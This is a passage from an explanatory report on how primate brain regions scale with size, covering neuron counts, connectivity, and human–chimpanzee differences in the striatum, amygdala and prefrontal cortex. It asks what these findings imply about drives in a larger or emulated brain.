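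There is also a gap in the evidence for apes, the comparison that matters here. Herculano-Houzel and Kaas (2011) concluded that gorilla and orangutan brains conform to the primate cellular scaling rules. They started from cell counts in the cerebellum of orangutans and one gorilla, used those counts to predict the sizes of the cerebellum and cortex, and found that the predictions matched. This is good evidence, but it is less direct than the human count.

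The rules compare species, so they don't describe what happens when an individual gains neurons. In preliminary work on rats of the same age, Herculano-Houzel found no correlation between brain size and number of neurons, and she warns against applying the primate rule to people with different-sized brains.

### What "linearly scaled-up" means

Herculano-Houzel calls the human brain "a linearly scaled-up primate brain". In a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, titled *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*, she explained that the phrase means the relation between the size of a structure and its number of neurons is the same in humans as in other primates. She added that the phrase doesn't require different regions to keep the same ratios of neurons to one another, as uniform enlargement would.

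If a monkey's cortex doubled in both mass and neurons while its hypothalamus stayed the same, both structures would still have their usual number of neurons per gram. The brain would count as linearly scaled-up in Herculano-Houzel's sense, even though the cortex had doubled relative to the hypothalamus. She accepts that structures do change independently like this. Squirrels, for example, have a much larger superior colliculus, a structure involved in vision, than other rodents with brains of a similar size.

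The ratios between the main parts shift as primate brains get larger. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, compared 41 mammal species, including 15 primates. Among the primates, the number of neurons in the cortex grew as the number in the remainder (the brain outside the cortex and cerebellum) raised to the power 1.391. The exponent for the cerebellum was 1.315. On this scaling, when the number of cortical neurons triples, the number in the remainder grows only about 2.2-fold, so the number of cortical neurons for each neuron in the remainder rises by about a third.

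Herculano-Houzel found that the cortex has about a fifth of all brain neurons in most mammals, humans included. The cerebellum has most of the neurons and gains them about as fast as the cortex does, so the cortex keeps the same share of the total even as it outgrows the other brain regions.

Humans don't stand out on this measure, though:

| Primate | Cortical neurons for each neuron in the remainder |
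|---|---|
| Mouse lemur | 2.0 |
| Squirrel monkey | 20.5 |
| Human | 23.7 |
| Bonnet monkey | 27.1 |

A bonnet monkey, a kind of macaque, has more cortical neurons for each neuron in the remainder than a person does. If this ratio determined how far the cortex controls an animal's drives, bonnet monkeys would have more self-control than we do. The ratio is a crude measure, because the remainder combines so many structures and the number of neurons in it accounts for only 38% of the variation in the ratio across primates. Still, any explanation of human motives that relies only on the cortex outnumbering the lower brain has to account for the bonnet monkey's higher ratio.

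It is also doubtful that the remainder itself grows linearly. The 2009 exponent for primates was 1.013, but the larger comparison found that primates fit the same rule as most other mammals, with an exponent of 1.400. Under that rule, a remainder with ten times as many neurons would be 25 times as heavy, so its neurons would be larger on average. A 2015 correction changed the original paper's exponents slightly because of errors in the data on hoofed animals, but the conclusions are the same. The evidence for linear growth is thus strongest for the cortex and cerebellum, and weakest for the parts that include most of the machinery for drives.

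Two brain structures may enlarge almost in proportion to each other while the regions within them do not. Magielse, Toro and colleagues (2023) measured brain volumes in 34 primate species in *Phylogenetic comparative analysis of the cerebello-cerebral system*. The cerebellum grew almost in proportion to the cerebrum, with an exponent of 0.955, but one region within the cerebellum grew faster than the rest of it, with an exponent of 1.297.

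### Disputes over the figure of 86 billion

The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from the brains of four men, aged 50, 51, 54 and 71. In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), the mathematician Alain Goriely argues that four brains are too few to support such a precise number. The published summary gave only the average, standard deviation and range, but from these he worked out that the four counts must have been about 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion.

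He then calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average in the wider population:

$$86.1 \pm 3.182 \times \frac{8.1}{\sqrt{4}} \approx 73 \text{ to } 99 \text{ billion.}$$

Here 8.1 billion is the standard deviation and 4 is the number of brains. The multiplier is 3.182 because the sample is small. With a large sample it would be about 1.96.

Goriely found only one other count of neurons in whole human brains by the same method. The laboratory of Roberto Lent, who had helped to invent the method, examined the brains of five women aged 71 to 84. The women averaged 67.3 billion neurons, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion, which barely touches the interval for the men.

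No one has explained the difference. The women's brains were lighter, averaging 1,291 grams against 1,509 for the men, which would account for more than half of the gap if neuron number were strictly proportional to weight. But among the five women, neuron number was not clearly related to brain weight, and the lightest brain, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion neurons. Age could matter, although researchers now think that the cortex loses few neurons in normal ageing. The two research teams may also have dissected or processed the brains slightly differently. Goriely concludes that we don't know how many neurons the human brain has.

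Lent (2025) replied in a letter titled *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. He defended the method against the criticisms, pointed out how hard it is to study human brains after death, and recommended caution in using the estimates. That difficulty helps explain why the sample is small, but only data from more brains would narrow the interval.

The comparison with other primates depends only partly on this dispute. Goriely warns that scaling laws built on such numbers are like a tower built on sand, but the primate exponents above don't depend on the human count, since Herculano-Houzel fitted them without it. A primate brain weighing 1,291 grams should have about 81 billion neurons, and a rodent brain of that weight about 11 billion. The lower human count, the women's average of 67 billion, is about a sixth below the primate prediction and six times the rodent one. Either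 human figure therefore supports the claim that humans have a primate kind of brain, but neither is enough to show whether the human brain is exactly on the primate line.

### Sparser connections

Neuron counts leave out the connections between neurons. When a brain gains neurons, either each neuron connects to a smaller share of the others or the number of connections grows much faster than the number of neurons. This trade-off applies both to evolution and to an engineer who doubles the neurons in an emulation.

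An owl monkey's cortex has 442 million neurons and a human's has about 16 billion, or 36 times as many. If a neuron in either species connected to 5,000 others, it would reach about one in 88,000 cortical neurons in the owl monkey and about one in 3.2 million in the human. To reach the same share as in the owl monkey, each human neuron would need about 180,000 connections, and the human cortex would then have about 1,300 times as many connections as the owl monkey's.

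Primate brains don't seem to have grown like that. In Herculano-Houzel and colleagues' comparison of 41 species, neuron density in the primate cortex falls only slightly as the cortex gains neurons (with an exponent of about −0.15). At that rate, a cortex with 36 times as many neurons would have neurons about 1.7 times as large, counting all their branches. The human cortex has fewer neurons than its mass predicts, so its neurons may be somewhat larger than this, but they have far too little extra material for each to make 36 times as many connections.

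The number of connections per neuron need not stay at 5,000. *Of mice and men* (2025) reports that neurons in one layer of the human temporal cortex have significantly more dendritic branches (the branches that receive signals) than the equivalent neurons in mice. Because mice are rodents, this comparison mixes the effect of size with other differences between rodents and primates. In her 2014 interview, Herculano-Houzel said it was still a large open question how the number of synapses compares across humans and other species. The measured counts and densities support a fairly safe inference that each neuron reaches a smaller share of a larger cortex.

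Signals can still get through when each neuron connects directly to a smaller share of the others. In a randomly wired network of $N$ neurons with $k$ connections each, the typical number of steps between two neurons is roughly $\ln N / \ln k$, which comes to 2.3 for the owl monkey's cortex and 2.8 for the human one. A real cortex isn't random, because most of its connections are short, but a few long ones can keep the number of steps low. The more likely effect is that groups of neighbouring neurons process more locally and exchange less directly with the rest of the cortex. A larger cortex would then become more divided into specialised areas, even without any gene for specialisation.

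The effect on the control of drives is harder to predict. A typical neuron in the hypothalamus would receive direct signals from a smaller share of the cortex, but it could still receive more cortical signals in total, because there are more cortical neurons for each neuron below the cortex. The cortex's influence might then be stronger but come from fewer, specialised areas, perhaps ones that deal with planning or with other people. Drives can also reach a large cortex through neuromodulators such as dopamine, which depend less on connections between particular pairs of neurons. Given these numbers, cortical control could become stronger or weaker, but they are no reason to think that hunger or fear would disappear.

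### Longer delays

Signals also take longer to cross a larger brain, partly because its neurons are farther apart. *Of mice and men* reports about 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre in the human temporal cortex and 137,600 in the mouse's. If evenly spaced, the neurons would be about 34 micrometres apart in humans and 19 in mice. The greater length of the whole cortex adds much more delay.

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues cite a model in which the time a signal takes to travel through the cortex grows as the number of cortical neurons raised to the power 0.165 in primates and 0.466 in rodents. Going from an owl monkey's number of cortical neurons to a human's would make signals take about 1.8 times as long under the primate rule and more than five times as long under the rodent rule. Under the primate rule, doubling the neurons in a human cortex would add only about 12% to the travel time.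 These are estimates from a model of how the cortex folds and connects, and nobody has timed signals in all these species.

Delays may still affect how a brain divides its work. In 1994, the neuroscientist James Ringo and colleagues proposed, as a conjecture, that the two halves of a large brain specialise because sending signals between them takes too long for quick tasks. This fits the idea that large brains do more processing locally, but so do their sparser connections, and comparisons between species can't easily separate the effects of delays from those of sparser connections.

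Longer signal delays should slightly weaken the cortex's control over reflexes and sudden emotions, but not over most drives. When something rushes towards a person, subcortical structures can start a defensive reaction within a fraction of a second, and a slower signal from the cortex would have less chance of stopping it. Hunger lasts for hours, so a few extra milliseconds can't affect whether someone resists eating. The delays come from the physical length of nerve fibres, so in an emulation the operators would set them.

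### Deacon's proposal about competition for targets

In *The Symbolic Species* (1997), the anthropologist Terrence Deacon proposed a way for growth to change the wiring more drastically. Genes don't specify every connection in a developing brain. Young neurons send out more fibres than the adult brain will keep, and the fibres compete for places on their target neurons. Those that lose withdraw, or their cells die. A region with more neurons sends more fibres, so it should win more places. If evolution enlarges one region, that region will then take over targets from others, even if the genes that guide its fibres are unchanged.

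Experiments confirm that competition can redirect wiring. In newborn ferrets, Mriganka Sur and colleagues removed the normal targets of fibres from the eye and cut off the input to the auditory part of the thalamus (the brain's main relay for the senses). The fibres from the eye grew into this vacant area, and the auditory cortex began to respond to light. In a natural example, blind mole rats have tiny eyes under the skin, and sounds activate the part of their cortex that other rodents use for seeing.

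But these cases involve competing inputs that were removed or had almost vanished. They don't show that a region with 30% more neurons will take over 30% more territory. Molecules that guide fibres to particular targets also limit how much a large region can take over. Deacon conjectures that ordinary differences in size had effects similar to those of these losses in human evolution.

He applied this idea to humans in particular. Deacon argued that the human brain keeps growing as though it belonged to a larger body, in Herculano-Houzel's summary. The eyes, skin and muscles are the size one would expect for the actual body, so they send relatively few fibres into an oversized cortex. Regions with little direct input from the senses, above all the prefrontal cortex, would gain connections at the expense of the rest. (Whether the human prefrontal cortex is larger than one would expect is a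 separate dispute.)

Deacon's best example is control of the voice, which also bears on drives. Other apes have limited deliberate control over their calls, which are closely tied to their emotions. In humans, fibres run directly from the motor cortex to the brainstem neurons that control the larynx. Monkeys appear to lack this connection, and chimpanzees seem to have little of it. Deacon thought that as the human cortex enlarged, its fibres outcompeted those from older structures for connections to these neurons. The anatomical difference is reasonably well supported, though anatomists have looked for this connection in very few ape brains. His explanation is a conjecture, since natural selection for speech could also have directly changed how these fibres are guided.

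If Deacon is right, enlarging the cortex more than the lower brain during development should give the cortex more control over how drives are expressed and which ones a person acts on. The drives themselves could remain unchanged, just as someone who manages not to cry out when she burns her hand still finds the burn painful. But if the cortex also gained more control over the neurons that produce a drive, the drive could weaken, and Deacon's proposal doesn't rule that out.

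The bonnet monkey is a problem for the simplest version of Deacon's idea. It has more cortical neurons for each neuron in the remainder than a human does, so its cortex should have taken over at least as many targets there. The idea could still hold if what matters is the size of particular regions, or the absolute number of fibres competing for each target. Both explanations are reasonable, but testing them requires counts of neurons in the hypothalamus, the brainstem's vocal centres and the regions that send fibres to them, which the three-part counts don't provide. The competition also takes place during development, so it wouldn't automatically happen in an emulation of an adult.

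### Buckner and Krienen's tethering hypothesis

In *The evolution of distributed association networks in the human brain* (2013), Randy Buckner and Fenna Krienen made a related proposal about why so much of the human cortex is association cortex, which combines information and has no direct role in sensing or moving. They suggested that early in development, chemical signals and incoming sensory fibres cause nearby cortex to form orderly chains of areas that pass information from the senses towards action. This influence weakens with distance. In their account, as the cortex expanded, large areas ended up too far away to join these chains and connected to each other instead, which Buckner and Krienen compared to cortex coming loose from a tether.

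Whether this would happen depends on how the anchors' reach changes as the cortex grows. Suppose a cortex has an area of 100 units and its anchors organise 60 of them, leaving 40% free. If the cortex grows to 400 units but the anchors still organise only 60, then 85% of it is free. If their reach grows in proportion to the cortex, they organise 240 units and the free share stays at 40%. The hypothesis requires something closer to the first case. Measuring adult brain size can't show which case is correct, because the anchors' reach is set during development.

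Buckner and Krienen built on evidence that association areas take up a larger share of the cortical surface in humans than in macaques, and mature later than sensory areas. Brain scans also show that widely separated association areas tend to be active together, forming several parallel networks, though correlated activity doesn't prove a direct connection. Researchers have found similar, simpler networks in macaques and chimpanzees, so enlargement may have extended an existing arrangement rather than created a new one. The idea that growth itself caused the change is still a conjecture.

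One of Herculano-Houzel's findings is slight evidence against it. In a 2014 interview, she said that the share of cortical neurons involved in vision is stable across primate species, despite large differences in brain size. If sensory anchors always became relatively weaker as the cortex grew, one might expect that share to fall in larger primates. The finding isn't decisive, because neurons can stay in proportion while the wiring between them changes, and the areas involved in vision include some far from the first visual area.

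If Buckner and Krienen's hypothesis is correct, a larger cortex should be better at dealing with things that aren't in front of the animal, such as memories, plans and other people's thoughts, and this could change goals a great deal. An ape that wants company can approach whoever is nearby, while a person with the same drive can write to a friend abroad or worry about what her grandchildren will think of her. But some association areas, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, have strong connections with the amygdala and hypothalamus, so cortex far from the senses can still be closely connected to the drives. The hypothesis would therefore predict that the same drives become attached to more distant and abstract outcomes. It doesn't predict that they lose their influence, and it includes no mechanism by which a larger cortex would acquire a new drive, such as wanting others to get help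 no matter who gives it.

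## Which brain regions grew between apes and humans

The neuron counts can't show whether the structures behind drives grew as much as the rest of the brain. Volumes are more useful, because researchers can measure a single structure on a brain scan or in a series of thin slices. These measurements show that regions grew by different amounts. The human frontal cortex is more than four times the size of a chimpanzee's, the striatum is only about twice the size, and one small part of the amygdala may not have grown at all.

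### The striatum and its neighbours

In *Morphological and anatomical variations in subcortical anatomy between humans and chimpanzees*, Blostein, Devenyi and colleagues (2026) compared an average brain scan of 216 chimpanzees with an average scan of five people. They measured the whole brain and three structures that form a circuit with the cortex. The striatum receives signals from the cortex, the globus pallidus modulates them, and the thalamus relays them back to the cortex. The human brain was 3.71 times as large as the chimpanzee's, but none of the three structures was much more than twice as large.

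Dividing logarithms gives the exponent that this growth implies. For the striatum, which was 1.97 times as large, it is

$$b = \frac{\ln 1.97}{\ln 3.71} = \frac{0.678}{1.311} \approx 0.52.$$

The striatum's share of the brain fell to 1.97/3.71, or about 53% of what it is in a chimpanzee. The same calculation for the other structures gives:

| Structure | Human volume ÷ chimpanzee volume | Implied exponent | Human share as a percentage of the chimpanzee share |
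|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 3.71 | 1 | 100% |
| Caudate (part of the striatum) | 2.34 | 0.65 | 63% |
| Left thalamus | 2.13 | 0.58 | 57% |
| Whole striatum | 1.97 | 0.52 | 53% |
| Putamen (part of the striatum) | 1.76 | 0.43 | 47% |
| Right globus pallidus | 1.52 | 0.32 | 41% |

The caudate belongs mainly to circuits that start and end in the prefrontal cortex, while researchers traditionally associate the putamen with moving the limbs and trunk. So the part of the striatum most closely involved in planning grew more than the part involved in movement, but even the caudate grew much less than the brain as a whole. In the thalamus, regions that serve vision, emotion and the prefrontal cortex seem to have expanded more than those that relay touch and movement, although Blostein and colleagues judged this by eye, from where each region should lie on the surface.

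The researchers also looked for a link with behaviour in scans and test results from several hundred young American adults. In the striatum, the areas that differed most from a chimpanzee's tended to be those whose size varied with people's scores for reasoning and language (a correlation of 0.26). In the thalamus, the areas whose size varied with anger and other negative emotions tended to be those that had expanded least (−0.40). These results only weakly support the popular idea that evolution enlarged the thinking parts of the brain and left the feeling parts alone, because the correlations account for only 7% and 16% of the variation across each surface. When the researchers measured how far the surface bulged instead of its area, every pattern they found in the striatum, including the emotional ones, was positively correlated with expansion.

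The exponents in the table compare only humans and chimpanzees. Blostein and colleagues warn that such a comparison can't fully allow for the usual effects of brain size, and that chimpanzees may differ from the ancestor we share with them. The striatum's exponent of 0.52 could mean that any primate with a brain as large as ours would have a striatum this size, or that the human striatum is unusually small for a primate brain of that size. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires data from more species.

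### Predicting human volumes from other primates

Barger, Hanson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence for evolutionary specialization in human limbic structures*, fitted power laws to data from other primates to predict how large each brain structure should be in a human. They did this first with apes only, using their own laboratory's measurements of brain slices and scans, and then with an older collection of 25 monkey and ape species that had one value per species.

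Their percentages divide the difference between the observed and predicted human volumes by the observed volume instead of the predicted one. The human hippocampus (a structure essential for memory) is twice the size predicted from apes, so it counts as 50% larger. The central nucleus of the amygdala has a deviation of −312%, which would be impossible if the difference were divided by the predicted volume, since nothing can be more than 100% smaller than expected. The table converts the figures into plain ratios.

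| Structure | Published deviation from apes | Human volume ÷ prediction from apes | Published deviation from monkeys and apes | Human volume ÷ prediction from monkeys and apes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | +50% (significant) | 2.0 | −17% | 0.85 |
| Striatum | −27% | 0.79 | −54% (significant) | 0.65 |
| Whole amygdala | +7% | 1.08 | +20% | 1.25 |
| Lateral nucleus of the amygdala | +37% (significant) | 1.59 | – | – |
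| Central nucleus of the amygdala | −312% (significant) | 0.24 | – | – |
| Septal nuclei | – | – | +19% | 1.23 |
| Orbital frontal cortex | +11% (significant) | 1.12 | – | – |
| Medial frontal cortex | −26% (significant) | 0.79 | – | – |
| Dorsal frontal cortex | −29% (significant) | 0.78 | – | – |

The human hippocampus is larger than expected, but by how much depends on which species set the baseline. Among apes, the hippocampus grows with brain size to the power of 0.40, so a brain 3.7 times as large should have a hippocampus about 1.7 times as large. Including monkeys raises the exponent to 0.75 and the prediction to 2.7 times. The human hippocampus that Barger and colleagues measured was 3.1 times the chimpanzee average, which is nearly twice the ape prediction but only slightly above the prediction that includes monkeys. The ape line is less reliable because it rests on six species,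 four of which are great apes with brains of similar size. Its slope therefore depends heavily on the two gibbon species, and predicting the human value means extending the line far beyond the largest ape brain.

A structure can also be larger in humans than predicted from apes and still take up a smaller share of the brain. *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network* (2025) reports the relative volumes of 21 regions in humans, chimpanzees and macaques. Much of the frontal lobe and parts of the parietal and temporal lobes took up a larger share of the brain in humans than in the other two species. The hippocampus and amygdala together took up their largest share in macaques, as did the basal ganglia, which include the striatum. Chimpanzees were in between.

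The result is more robust for the striatum, which seems small in humans even for a brain our size. It is smaller than predicted on both baselines, though significantly so only on the larger one. In a brain 3.7 times as large, the striatum would be about 2.6 times as large with the ape exponent of 0.74, and 3.3 times as large with the exponent of 0.91 for monkeys and apes. These predictions are approximate because Barger and colleagues scaled each structure against the cerebral hemispheres, not the whole brain. The measured growth is 2.0 times in Blostein and colleagues' scans and 2.3 times in both of Barger and colleagues' datasets.

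Some of that decline may be older than the human lineage. The chimpanzee and gorilla values were also well below the line for monkeys and apes, and Barger and colleagues suggest that great apes in general may have a reduced striatum. Individual variation is another problem, since the two human striata they measured had volumes of 9.6 and 12.2 cubic centimetres in one hemisphere, a difference of 28%.

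The septal nuclei, small structures near the middle of the brain, have the most obvious connection with the cooperative motives that set humans apart. Barger and colleagues cite evidence that these nuclei are active when people cooperate or feel attached to someone. They are about three times as large in humans as in chimpanzees and 23% larger than predicted from the other species, which is near the top of the predicted range. The human figure is a single data point, so a proper sample of human brains could easily make the excess significant or remove it.

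### Inside the amygdala

The human amygdala as a whole is close to the size predicted from apes, but its parts are not. The amygdala consists of 13 clusters of cells, called nuclei, and Barger and colleagues measured four of them in one human and five chimpanzees. The volumes below are for one hemisphere, in cubic centimetres.

| Part | Chimpanzee average | Human | Human ÷ chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
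| Lateral nucleus | 0.128 | 0.551 | 4.3 |
| Accessory basal nucleus | 0.063 | 0.188 | 3.0 |
| Basal nucleus | 0.193 | 0.452 | 2.3 |
| Central nucleus | 0.046 | 0.039 | 0.8 |
| Whole amygdala | 0.601 | 2.031 | 3.4 |

The lateral nucleus receives most of the temporal lobe's processed information about sights and sounds, and begins to assess whether any of it matters emotionally. The central nucleus sends the main output to the brainstem, which produces bodily responses such as a racing heart. If the figures are right, humans gained a great deal of tissue for deciding what is alarming or attractive, and none for the bodily reaction. That would fit with how an insult or a letter can make a human's heart pound the way meeting a leopard does in other apes. In this report's terms, the drive would stay the same while more things could trigger it.

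But the human value for every nucleus comes from one person, and the two main results aren't equally reliable. The lateral nuclei of the five chimpanzees ranged from 0.095 to 0.165 cubic centimetres, so the human value of 0.551 is far larger than any ordinary chimpanzee's. The central nuclei ranged from 0.024 to 0.065, which includes the human value. A second person's central nucleus might be 50% larger, which would turn the apparent shrinkage into modest growth, though still much less than predicted from apes.

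Neuron counts also make the contrast less extreme. Barger and colleagues found in earlier work that the human lateral nucleus has nearly 60% more neurons than expected for an ape with the same number of amygdala neurons, while the central nucleus has only 12% fewer. The older collection of primate brain volumes doesn't list the central nucleus separately, but the group of nuclei that includes it is 3.5 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. The evidence therefore supports the expansion of the lateral nucleus fairly well, but it doesn't support the idea that the amygdala's output side did not grow.

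### The hypothalamus

The hypothalamus is the most important region for hunger, thirst and sex, but neither study measured it. Blostein and colleagues studied only the main circuits between the striatum, thalamus and cortex, and noted that measurements of smaller structures would be noisier at their scans' resolution. Barger and colleagues list the hypothalamus among the structures that process emotion, but give no volumes for it.

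If the hypothalamus grew about as much as the neighbouring structures in Blostein and colleagues' scans, the human hypothalamus would be 1.5 to 2.1 times the size of a chimpanzee's, but its share of the brain would be only 41% to 57% as large. This is a guess, and some other structures below the cortex grew more. The hippocampus and amygdala grew about threefold.

Even an accurate total size for the hypothalamus could be misleading because the hypothalamus, like the amygdala, is a cluster of small nuclei with separate functions, and a large change in one might barely affect the total. The central nucleus makes up only 5–10% of an ape's amygdala, so in Barger and colleagues' data it could be a quarter of its predicted size while the whole amygdala was 8% larger than predicted.

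### Linked growth and mosaic evolution

Biologists have two main explanations for why brain parts change in proportion. In 1995 Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington argued for one of them, linked growth. They compared brain parts across 131 mammal species and found that the size of the whole brain predicts the sizes of most parts very well. If they're right, evolution usually enlarges the whole brain, with predictable shifts in proportions, and seldom enlarges one region by itself.

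They proposed a shared timetable as the mechanism. Young brain cells multiply by doubling, and each region stops producing neurons at its own point in development. Suppose the cells double once a day, one region stops after five days, and another stops after ten. If evolution makes every stage 20% longer, the first region gets one more doubling and ends up twice as large, while the second gets two more and ends up four times as large. A single change to the timetable enlarges the two regions by different amounts, without any gene specific to either region.

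Charvet and Finlay (2018) use this idea in *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* to explain the size of the human cortex. The cortex is about 80% of a human brain and only about 20% of a shrew's or rodent's. Across mammals, cortex size scales with brain size with an exponent above 1, so larger brains have proportionately more cortex. Some whales and hoofed animals have larger brains than ours, and their cortex size follows the same trend. On this view, humans have a large cortex because they have a large brain, and its size isn't evidence that evolution favoured the cortex in particular.

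Timing doesn't explain everything below the cortex, however. Blostein and colleagues note that the putamen develops before the caudate, which fits the caudate's greater growth. But the thalamus stops producing neurons at around the tenth week of pregnancy and the striatum at around the 26th, so the striatum should have grown much more than the thalamus, yet it grew slightly less.

Robert Barton and Paul Harvey defended the other explanation, mosaic evolution, in 2000. They found that connected parts of the brain that work together tend to change size together, even after allowing for the size of the rest of the brain. For example, according to Barger and colleagues, later work by Barton's group linked growth of the part of the amygdala that includes the lateral nucleus to growth of the cortex. The part that includes the central nucleus varied with the striatum and the sense of smell.

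The two sides can disagree about the same data because a line that fits very well on logarithmic axes can still allow large differences in size. In Barger and colleagues' data on monkeys and apes, brain size accounts for 93% of the variation in hippocampus size, but their line allows a human hippocampus anywhere from 3.4 to 10.7 cubic centimetres. Even a threefold increase could fit within that range.

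Blostein and colleagues compared human twins and siblings to estimate how much the genetic differences that affect the size of the whole brain also affect the size of each structure. The genetic correlation, which would be 1 if the effects overlapped completely, was 0.97 for the left thalamus and 0.75 for the right globus pallidus. Squaring these correlations suggests that about 94% of the genetic variation in the size of the thalamus is shared with brain size, compared with only 56% for the globus pallidus. Natural selection for larger brains would therefore enlarge the thalamus almost automatically, while the globus pallidus could change more independently of brain size.

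Both explanations seem partly right. Shared growth sets the rough size of each region, and changes to individual regions can then double or halve it. The lateral nucleus and the striatum seem to have changed individually in this way.

### The dispute about the prefrontal cortex

The prefrontal cortex helps people resist impulses and pursue distant goals, so many researchers have suspected that it grew especially large in humans. In the early twentieth century, the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann estimated that it covers 29% of the cortex in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and 11.5% in rhesus macaques (*The prefrontal cortex*, 2023). The same review cites a newer analysis in which the prefrontal cortex's shares of grey and white matter were 1.2 to 1.7 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees.

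Recent papers have reached opposite conclusions:

- Barton and Chris Venditti (2013) concluded that human frontal lobes aren't large relative to other brain regions, once one allows for how these regions scale in other primates.
- Mariana Gabi and colleagues (2016) counted neurons and found about 8% of cortical neurons in the prefrontal cortex, in humans and other primates alike.
- Jeroen Smaers and colleagues (2017) compared the prefrontal cortex with the frontal motor areas and the primary visual cortex. They found that it had expanded more than expected in great apes, and most of all in humans.
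- Chad Donahue and colleagues (2018) mapped the region in humans, chimpanzees and macaques and concluded that its share is largest in humans.

Part of the disagreement is about where the prefrontal cortex ends. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* (2013) defines it as everything in front of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. This border is easy to find in any primate, but it excludes prefrontal areas that lie farther back. With this definition, the human prefrontal cortex has 7.6% of the neurons in the cortex and 10% of the grey matter. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) describes a count that also includes the areas for planning movements. That count puts 34% of cortical neurons in the frontal lobe and 85% of those in the prefrontal cortex, or 29% of the total, which is almost four times the share under the narrower definition.

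The choice of baseline matters just as much. Suppose the human cortex has 3.5 times the area of a chimpanzee's. By Brodmann's percentages, the prefrontal cortex then grew by a factor of 3.5 × 29/17, or about 6. Whether that is surprising depends on the exponent that relates the prefrontal cortex to the whole cortex in other primates:

| Exponent in other primates | Expected growth of the prefrontal cortex | Human excess over the expectation |
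|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.5 times | 71% |
| 1.2 | 4.5 times | 33% |
| 1.4 | 5.8 times | 3% |

If the ratio is 1.2, the lowest of the newer values, instead of 29/17, the prefrontal cortex grew only 4.2-fold, and an exponent of 1.15 would account for all of that growth.

When researchers compare the prefrontal cortex with one other region, the result also depends on which region they choose. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, the primary visual cortex is about the same size in humans and chimpanzees, so almost any other cortical region will have grown a lot relative to it. Friedrich, Forkel and colleagues (2021) describe evidence in *Imaging evolution of the primate brain* that the prefrontal cortex scales differently against the visual cortex in apes than in monkeys. If so, human proportions that look exceptional compared with monkeys could look normal for an ape.

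In Barger and colleagues' frontal data, leaving out one species can reverse a result. The human dorsal frontal cortex is about 4.5 times the size of a chimpanzee's, but it is still 22% smaller than predicted from apes, because its scaling exponent is 1.17 and orangutans have a large one. The orbital frontal cortex, which monitors reward and punishment and so bears more directly on motives, is 12% larger than predicted. But orangutans have an unusually small one, and when they are excluded, the human orbital frontal cortex is 20% smaller than predicted.

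Charvet and Finlay take no side, but they point out that any human deviation is small enough to depend on each research group's methods. They also object to explaining a region's large size by the ability it supports. If Broca's area, which is important for speech, has an exponent above 1, it will take up more of the cortex in a horse than in a sheep, though neither animal speaks. Other association areas follow the same pattern. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Connectional asymmetry of the inferior parietal lobule shapes hemispheric specialization*, found exponents above 1 for every part of a parietal region involved in language and tool use, but with only three species they couldn't tell whether humans exceed the trend.

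The prefrontal cortex probably takes up a larger share of the cortex's volume in humans than in chimpanzees. Much of the increase is probably what one would expect in a larger primate brain, and the prefrontal cortex's share of neurons may not have risen at all. For the question of motives, the size of the shift matters more than its cause. The prefrontal cortex's share of the grey matter rose to 1.2 times its former level, a modest change compared with the striatum, whose share of the brain fell by about half.

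### Proportions among living people

Brain proportions also differ between people with smaller and larger brains. In *An Allometric Approach to Fine-Mapping Subcortical Volume Alterations in RASopathies*, McGhee-Deakin, Russo and colleagues (2026) mainly studied a group of genetic disorders, but they first scanned 80 typically developing children and teenagers aged 4 to 17 to establish what is normal.

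| Structure | Exponent among young people | 95% confidence interval | Significantly below 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putamen | 0.57 | 0.34–0.79 | Yes |
| Caudate | 0.67 | 0.43–0.91 | Yes |
| Thalamus | 0.74 | 0.59–0.88 | Yes |
| Globus pallidus | 0.75 | 0.48–1.01 | No |
| Ventral striatum | 0.80 | 0.50–1.10 | No |
| Hippocampus | 0.86 | 0.70–1.01 | No |
| Amygdala | 0.92 | 0.73–1.11 | No |

The caudate's exponent is almost the same as the 0.65 implied by the comparison with chimpanzees, and the putamen again grows more slowly than the caudate. The match is worse elsewhere. The globus pallidus has an exponent of 0.75 among young people but 0.32 between the species, so the way it scales among humans doesn't fully explain its small size in humans.

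The children's different ages could distort these figures, because their brains were at different stages of growth, but the pattern was similar when McGhee-Deakin and colleagues allowed for age. In separate analyses of girls and boys, five of the seven exponents were significantly below 1 in girls, but none was in boys. The lack of significant results in boys may reflect too little data, since there were only 34 boys and the interval for their putamen exponent runs from 0.25 to 1.09.

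*Carriage of Supernumerary Sex Chromosomes Decreases the Volume and Alters the Shape* (Nadig, Reardon and colleagues, 2018) found similar exponents in an earlier sample of 79 adolescents, 0.89 for the amygdala and 0.76 for the hippocampus, and described both structures as growing more slowly than the brain. The amygdala exponent is well within the newer study's interval, so the two estimates are closer than the studies' descriptions suggest. The amygdala probably makes up the same share of larger human brains, or a slightly smaller share.

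The largest brain among McGhee-Deakin and colleagues' typically developing participants was 1.57 times the volume of the smallest. With a scaling exponent of 0.57, the putamen's share of brain volume would be about 18% lower in the largest brain than in the smallest. The proportions of the reward system therefore vary noticeably among typical humans, though by much less than the 53% fall in the putamen's share between chimpanzees and humans.

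## Human changes in reward chemistry, cell types and synapses

The striatum's share of the brain is about half as large in humans as in chimpanzees, and its chemistry also differs. Parts of the human striatum have more dopamine fibres than the same parts in apes, and much of it seems to have less acetylcholine, another signalling chemical. Elsewhere in the human brain, synapses (the contacts through which neurons signal to each other) take years to form, compared with months in macaques. Most of these changes have no obvious connection with brain size. If they caused the difference in motivation between humans and apes, that difference is poor evidence about how enlarging a brain, without other changes, would affect its motives.

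### What the chemicals do

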